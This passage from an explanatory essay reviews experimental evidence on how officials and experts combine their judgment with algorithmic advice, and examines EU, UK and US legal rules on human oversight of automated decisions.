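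Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists extra pay for accuracy, which made no significant difference either. The fact-checkers also earned more for correct answers but still trusted themselves too much. This isn't surprising, because extra pay can't stop people from double-counting evidence if they don't know they are doing it.

Skitka's students could always have caught a wrong instruction with extra effort because they had a gauge that was always right, which most officials lack. Many officials are also already held accountable for only some of their mistakes, because the rest never come to light. More accountability of that kind would probably change which errors they make more than how many they make.

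### Deciding first, and slowing down

People who commit to an answer before they see the advice can't simply copy it, but the advice can still mislead them. The doctors in Goddard's review gave a diagnosis first, then abandoned right answers for wrong ones in 6% to 11% of cases. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each patient without the AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnosis.

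Having officials decide before they see the algorithm's recommendation may be useful mainly because it records their independent judgment, which the office can compare with outcomes or feed into a formula.

A forced pause is meant to make people think before they accept a recommendation. The radiologists already spent about 4% longer on each patient when they had the AI's prediction, without any gain in accuracy. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its prediction favored neither true nor false. A pause might slow them down on the statements rated certainly true, but there they would have done best by copying the AI. Unless the extra time turned up better evidence, it would probably lead them to reject some correct answers they would otherwise have accepted.

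### Explanations and feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that explaining an algorithm's advice made no significant difference to how well people and algorithms performed together compared with the better of the two alone. Many designers hope that explanations will help people spot bad advice. The average may combine two opposite effects of explanations.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included feedback telling participants the right answer after each case.

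| | Combination compared with the better party (*g*) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out when the AI was wrong. Without feedback, an explanation may only make the advice more persuasive. But none of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, and the top row is based on only 24 results, so this is more a promising idea than an established remedy. It would also be hard to apply in court, where feedback arrives months later, if at all. Karelaia and Hogarth also found no evidence that being told the outcomes improved people's judgment.

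Explanations can have unintended effects. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked 294 people to play hiring managers. Each chose between two candidates 20 times alone, 20 times with an AI's recommendations, and 20 times alone again. The AI always favoured one gender when a man and a woman competed. Some participants also saw an explanation, for example that the AI would have recommended the other candidate if her education had been better.

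In one experiment, participants followed a biased AI's recommendations 70% of the time when candidates were similarly qualified, and only eight noticed the bias. When they later made their own decisions, those who had seen no explanations leaned the same way as the AI, while those who had seen explanations leaned the opposite way, which was also unfair. Because the candidates were about equally good, the experiment can't show whether explanations helped anyone reject wrong advice.

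*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) suggests using explanations to show how reliable the advice is in the case at hand, or to offer an alternative hypothesis, rather than to justify the machine's answer. An officer would then see a warning she could act on, such as that the score is unreliable for women with no earlier police contact, rather than a list of reasons why the score is "low".

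### Showing confidence, training and planted errors

Telling people how confident the AI was didn't significantly help in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis either. Both the radiologists and the fact-checkers saw exact probabilities. The fact-checkers were also trained that these probabilities were accurate on average, and tested on whether they understood this. They practiced on five statements and found out after every answer whether the statement was true, but they still failed to defer when the AI was confident.

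Telling people about their own accuracy may work better. The fact-checkers' main error was overconfidence in themselves, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Grove and Meehl's clerk, who counts how often the staff and the formula are each right, would supply this information. Its benefit is likely to be limited, though, since a radiologist who knows her accuracy may still count the same shadow twice, once in her own reading and again in the AI's.

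Moehring, a researcher on both experiments, told MIT IDE, a research group at MIT, that there are two options. One is to train people to combine probabilities, which is difficult. The other is to train the AI on what people tend to overlook, so that its advice repeats less of what they already know. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but more useful to an official.

Another proposal, from the 2024 paper on "reliance drills", is to plant wrong advice and see who catches it. Allegheny County's software fault was accidentally such a drill. Planted errors avoid the selective labels problem because the office doesn't need to wait for an outcome. But the office should also track how staff respond to correct recommendations, since staff who expect planted errors may start rejecting everything that looks odd. It also has to remove each planted error before it affects a real person.

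### Withholding advice

An office can withhold advice in the cases where it does harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse when the predictions were uncertain and better when they gave a disease a very low probability. Withholding the uncertain predictions would therefore have helped.

The fact-checking experiment gives less support to withholding advice, because uncertain probabilities helped people little but did no measurable harm. Good advice might also make people lazy, which is another reason to withhold it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Those with high-quality AI reportedly made worse decisions than those with poorer AI or none. The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the loss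 was too small to outweigh the value of the information. Whether withholding advice helps probably has to be tested for each task.

### Four ways to combine judgment and formula

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then tested several arrangements against each other. Under their plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 2,000 new participants would each judge eight statements under each of five arrangements. In the two "divided" arrangements, the AI judged the statements for which its confidence was high and people judged the rest.

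| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People see one of only three possible probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Divided, and people get no advice | 74.7% |
| Divided, and people see the AI's probability | 74.9% |

In most public offices, the official sees a score and may adjust it, as in the second and third rows. People who did this predicted less accurately than the formula alone, as Meehl's side would predict, but more accurately than people without the formula. The third row is mildly encouraging for systems like VioGén, because reducing a probability to a few levels did not measurably reduce accuracy.

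A second arrangement makes the official's rating an input to the formula. Meehl recommended something close to this, and it uses experts as observers, the role in which his critics think they excel. In the radiology experiment, a formula that combined each radiologist's own estimate with the AI's gave a diseased patient a higher score than a healthy one about 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. The same radiologists had gained nothing when they combined the two in their heads. Berger and colleagues describe such gains as well documented when a formula combines independent judgments. The main danger, as with police risk forms, is that officials may exaggerate their answers to get the result they want, which the radiologists had no reason to do.

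Dividing the cases worked best for the fact-checkers, beating the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. It also avoids the problem Grove and Meehl raised, that nobody can follow two contradictory predictions, because the office decides in advance whose prediction to use. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy for the radiologists would also send nearly every patient either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would see only about half of the patients.

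In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task between people and algorithms in advance. The average gain was 0.22, with a range of −0.42 to 0.87. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work was associated with better results for generative AI, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The gain from dividing the work may also shrink as models improve. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best policy still gave people a substantial share of the statements but was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

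Dividing cases between people and an algorithm is harder to justify in public decisions than in fact-checking. No official would look at some people's files at all, which the law may forbid. Officials would also miss every "broken leg", a decisive fact missing from the formula's data, among the cases where the formula gives a high-confidence prediction. It can give such a prediction about a man even when its data don't show that he left prison yesterday. Both Meehl and his critics would object to missing such facts.

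The fourth arrangement lets officials override the algorithm only for listed reasons, or only if they have a good record. Neither the radiology nor the fact-checking experiment tested such a rule, and neither involved public officials. The Colorado child protection trial did involve officials and live cases, but it only compared showing the score with hiding it. The radiologists' results offer some support for listed reasons. Radiologists were more accurate when they had facts the AI lacked, but their own reading of the X-ray, which the AI had also read, often led them into error. An office could therefore allow overrides based on a fact the formula doesn't use and refuse those that only reweigh facts it already counts.

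An office that bases a rule on track records would have to look at how officials' overrides turned out. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it, but neither experience nor accuracy when working alone reliably predicted which ones. Judging officials by their overrides takes many cases. Suppose the office trusts anyone whose overrides are right at least 60% of the time. An official whose overrides were no better than coin tosses would pass about 25% of the time after 20 overrides and about 3% of the time after 100. A judge who overrides in 18% of cases, like those in the mid-Atlantic city, would need roughly 550 cases to reach 100 overrides, and because of the selective labels problem, the office couldn't see the results whenever she jailed someone.

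## What the law asks of the official who signs

An official's signature can change which legal rights a person has. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Article 22 therefore applies if a program stops a family's benefit and nobody looks at the case, but it generally doesn't apply if the program only proposes stopping the benefit and a caseworker considers the file and agrees.

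This distinction makes sense if the caseworker really thinks about the case. But *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* argues that fully and partly automated decisions carry many similar risks of discrimination, because people may follow the computer blindly. An office could also try to avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve".

### When a score counts as the decision

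In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that kind of avoidance harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

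The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Without this ruling, the woman would have had nobody to ask for that information, because lenders generally don't know the logic and SCHUFA could have replied that it hadn't decided anything.

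Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. A public body would usually have to rely on such a law, which must include safeguards. These must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to challenge the decision.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on the factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". This approach depends on how often a bad score leads to a bad outcome, which an overall acceptance rate can hide. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city followed most of the algorithm's recommendations but released over half of the people it recommended detaining. EU law doesn't apply to them, but if it did, a court would struggle to say that the score had decided who went to jail.

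This is a sensible way to find out who is really deciding, but like an acceptance rate, it can't identify over-trust. Article 22 could apply to an office whose staff read every file and rightly agree with an excellent tool, and might not apply to one whose staff override the tool at random.

It is also unclear how far the ruling reaches into government. SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations, whereas a benefits office may run its own risk model and make the final decision too. The office could then explain both, so the gap that worried the Court would be smaller. (Police work on crime mostly falls under a separate EU directive, so VioGén would raise the question under different rules.)

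Article 22 itself may change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission had proposed that the article no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states' governments appeared to have dropped this change from an early compromise text. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks finish.

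### The British gap and the duty to inquire

British law draws a similar line. Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's version of the GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions that a machine makes alone using personal data. The person affected has the right to receive information about the decision, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result.

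None of these safeguards applies if a human was meaningfully involved, even if an AI system strongly influenced the outcome. A woman can therefore demand an explanation under Article 22C if a program rejects her claim, but not if an official rejects it on the program's recommendation. In the second case she may have other rights of appeal, but she may never learn that a program was involved.

Huq argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of this gap. It comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out a plan to replace them. He thought the council couldn't select the pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he hadn't established whether it could manage reasonably well without their help.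 Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. Diplock concluded that the education secretary had not informed himself properly.

Huq argues that the same duty applies to an authority that relies on an AI recommendation. The authority should investigate the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and investigate more thoroughly the more it relies on the system. It is sensible to place this burden on the department, which can test software when a caseworker can't. The clerk's count that Grove and Meehl recommend would give the department the kind of evidence it needs.

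The duty is fairly weak, however. The authority chooses what to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. It won't intervene merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. A department that had never tested its tool might well be found in breach, but one with a single mediocre study of the tool probably would not.

The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because once an authority depends on a tool, information about the tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. This is plausible, but it concerns how judges should apply the duty, and they may not accept it. If a stricter standard applied only to AI, an office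 could avoid it by going back to unaided judgment, which is often less accurate and is rarely tested.

### A bias with its own clause

The EU's AI Act goes further and explicitly requires the makers of some systems to address automation bias. Its rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much.

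Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The article's wording did not change.

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed sensitive uses, such as asylum and criminal justice | 2 December 2027 |
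| Systems in regulated products, or used as their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that public authorities already use when the rules start | 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

A public office with an old tool may therefore have until 2030 to comply. The same regulation also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations that supply or use AI must now support their staff's understanding of it, but need not guarantee a particular level. A simple points table may not count as AI under the Act, so Article 14 might not apply to some of the formulas in Meehl's tradition.

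Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. In their view, it gives the duty to address that bias to the supplier, who controls the screen and the instructions, even though the office that uses the system controls workload, training and working conditions. Article 26(2) does require the office to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read this article together with the provision on automation bias, so that the office has to address the causes it controls.

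Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that suppliers will try to meet the duty by just putting a notice in the manual. That would probably achieve little, since a similar warning didn't stop Skitka's students from following most of their aid's wrong instructions. They think the law should require measures that make the bias less likely, because oversight under Article 14 must be effective.

When a system is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. These checkers may do better than Skitka's pairs, who shared one job, because checking separately may leave less room to rely on a colleague. National or EU law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

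### Proving that someone deferred too much

Even when the rules apply, a court will find it hard to establish that an official suffered from automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is rarely enough to show a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at what staff were told about the bias, or at time stamps showing how long they spent on each case.

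Time stamps could mislead, though, because an official who approves a file in 20 seconds may be careless or may have learned that the tool is nearly always right about similar files. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked faster when the AI was confident, and in those cases they would have done best to copy its answer.

The court also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose supplier treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the supplier's test, although one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may have deferred to the machine, or may have reasonably judged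 that a difference of one invitation doesn't prove the tool unfair. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

Suppliers may respond by designing systems that encourage people to override. Article 14 mentions excessive reliance but not algorithm aversion, which was the bigger problem among the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's own experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to accept some human error to keep power with humans. They acknowledge that those errors harm people, including those whose cases officials get wrong.

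### Warnings in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose method was secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine the sentence, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required a written warning about the tool's limits to accompany the score.

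In Europe, people gain extra rights when a score plays a "determining role" in a decision about them. Wisconsin instead forbids judges to give a score that role in sentencing, and the main evidence that a judge has complied is her own explanation of the sentence. A judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find another reason in the file for a long sentence, and may sincerely believe that this reason persuaded her.

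American rules on government AI increasingly require human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, mentions Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building stronger controls, including inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and duties of human review. Spatola warns against confusing "human presence with human judgment", and wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot errors after long use of a system. He reports that people who got direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more, and then became worse at noticing even its obvious mistakes.

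### Green's case against relying on the reviewer

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, attacks these rules most directly. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the policies make flawed tools easier to defend, since an agency can answer complaints about errors by promising that a human will catch them. If the human doesn't, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

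Working conditions are part of the problem. Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

The evidence mostly supports Green's first claim, as long as "can't reliably" isn't read as "can't". Call workers in Allegheny County rejected faulty "mandatory" labels more often than correctly calculated ones. But if 100 labels in 1,000 were faulty, workers who rejected labels at the same rates would reject 43 of the faulty labels and up to about 300 of the 900 correctly calculated ones. Even if some of those 300 rejections were right about the family, a check this unreliable would not justify approving a faulty tool.

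Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the human oversight it plans. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The demand for evidence is reasonable, and the child protection trial in Colorado shows that an agency can meet it. The agency should have to show that staff do better with the tool than without it, not that oversight catches nearly everything. The officers in England and Wales whose predictions of domestic abuse were sometimes worse than chance never had to prove their accuracy before they started. If only the new method needs proof, a useful tool could be delayed for years while people suffer from worse decisions. Public approval is a poor test of accuracy, though it is a good way to decide which errors a community will tolerate.

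### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Human review may still be worth having even if it catches few errors. One reason, suggested by Laux and Ruschemeier's point about human autonomy, is that people may find it degrading to have a machine decide something important about their lives. This deserves some weight, but only if a human considers the case, because an official who signs without reading the file shows the person affected no more respect than they would get from a machine deciding alone. Even when a human does consider the case, a defendant who spends 83 days in jail because of a judge's mistake may not feel that the judge treated him with dignity.

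A stronger reason is that people need to be able to contest decisions. Someone who appeals tells the official where to look for errors, whereas Skitka's students missed faults that nobody had pointed out to them. Participants in the Dutch school-board surveys also saw the contrary evidence next to the score, and most went against the score. Green's doubts about oversight therefore apply less to appeals than to routine approval.

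Appeals can fail too. The Post Office's investigators heard subpostmasters deny that money was missing and still trusted Horizon. Most people in Robodebt's pilot never replied, so a right to object would not have helped them unless someone also checked the unanswered cases. The person who hears an appeal needs the power to change the result and access to evidence other than the score.

Someone must also be legally responsible for the decision. Huq notes that the public authority remains legally responsible when AI assists the official, which is better than placing all the responsibility on whoever signed. It is fair to hold a caseworker responsible for ignoring a payslip in the folder, but not for a model she had no means of testing or a caseload that left her four minutes per file.

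Finally, officials often have to give reasons, so that the person affected can decide whether to appeal and a court can check that the decision was lawful. A published formula can show which facts counted, but only an official can explain why they should matter to this decision, and only if she has thought about it. If she just accepts the score and then searches the file for reasons to write down, the person will be appealing against reasons that played no part in the decision.
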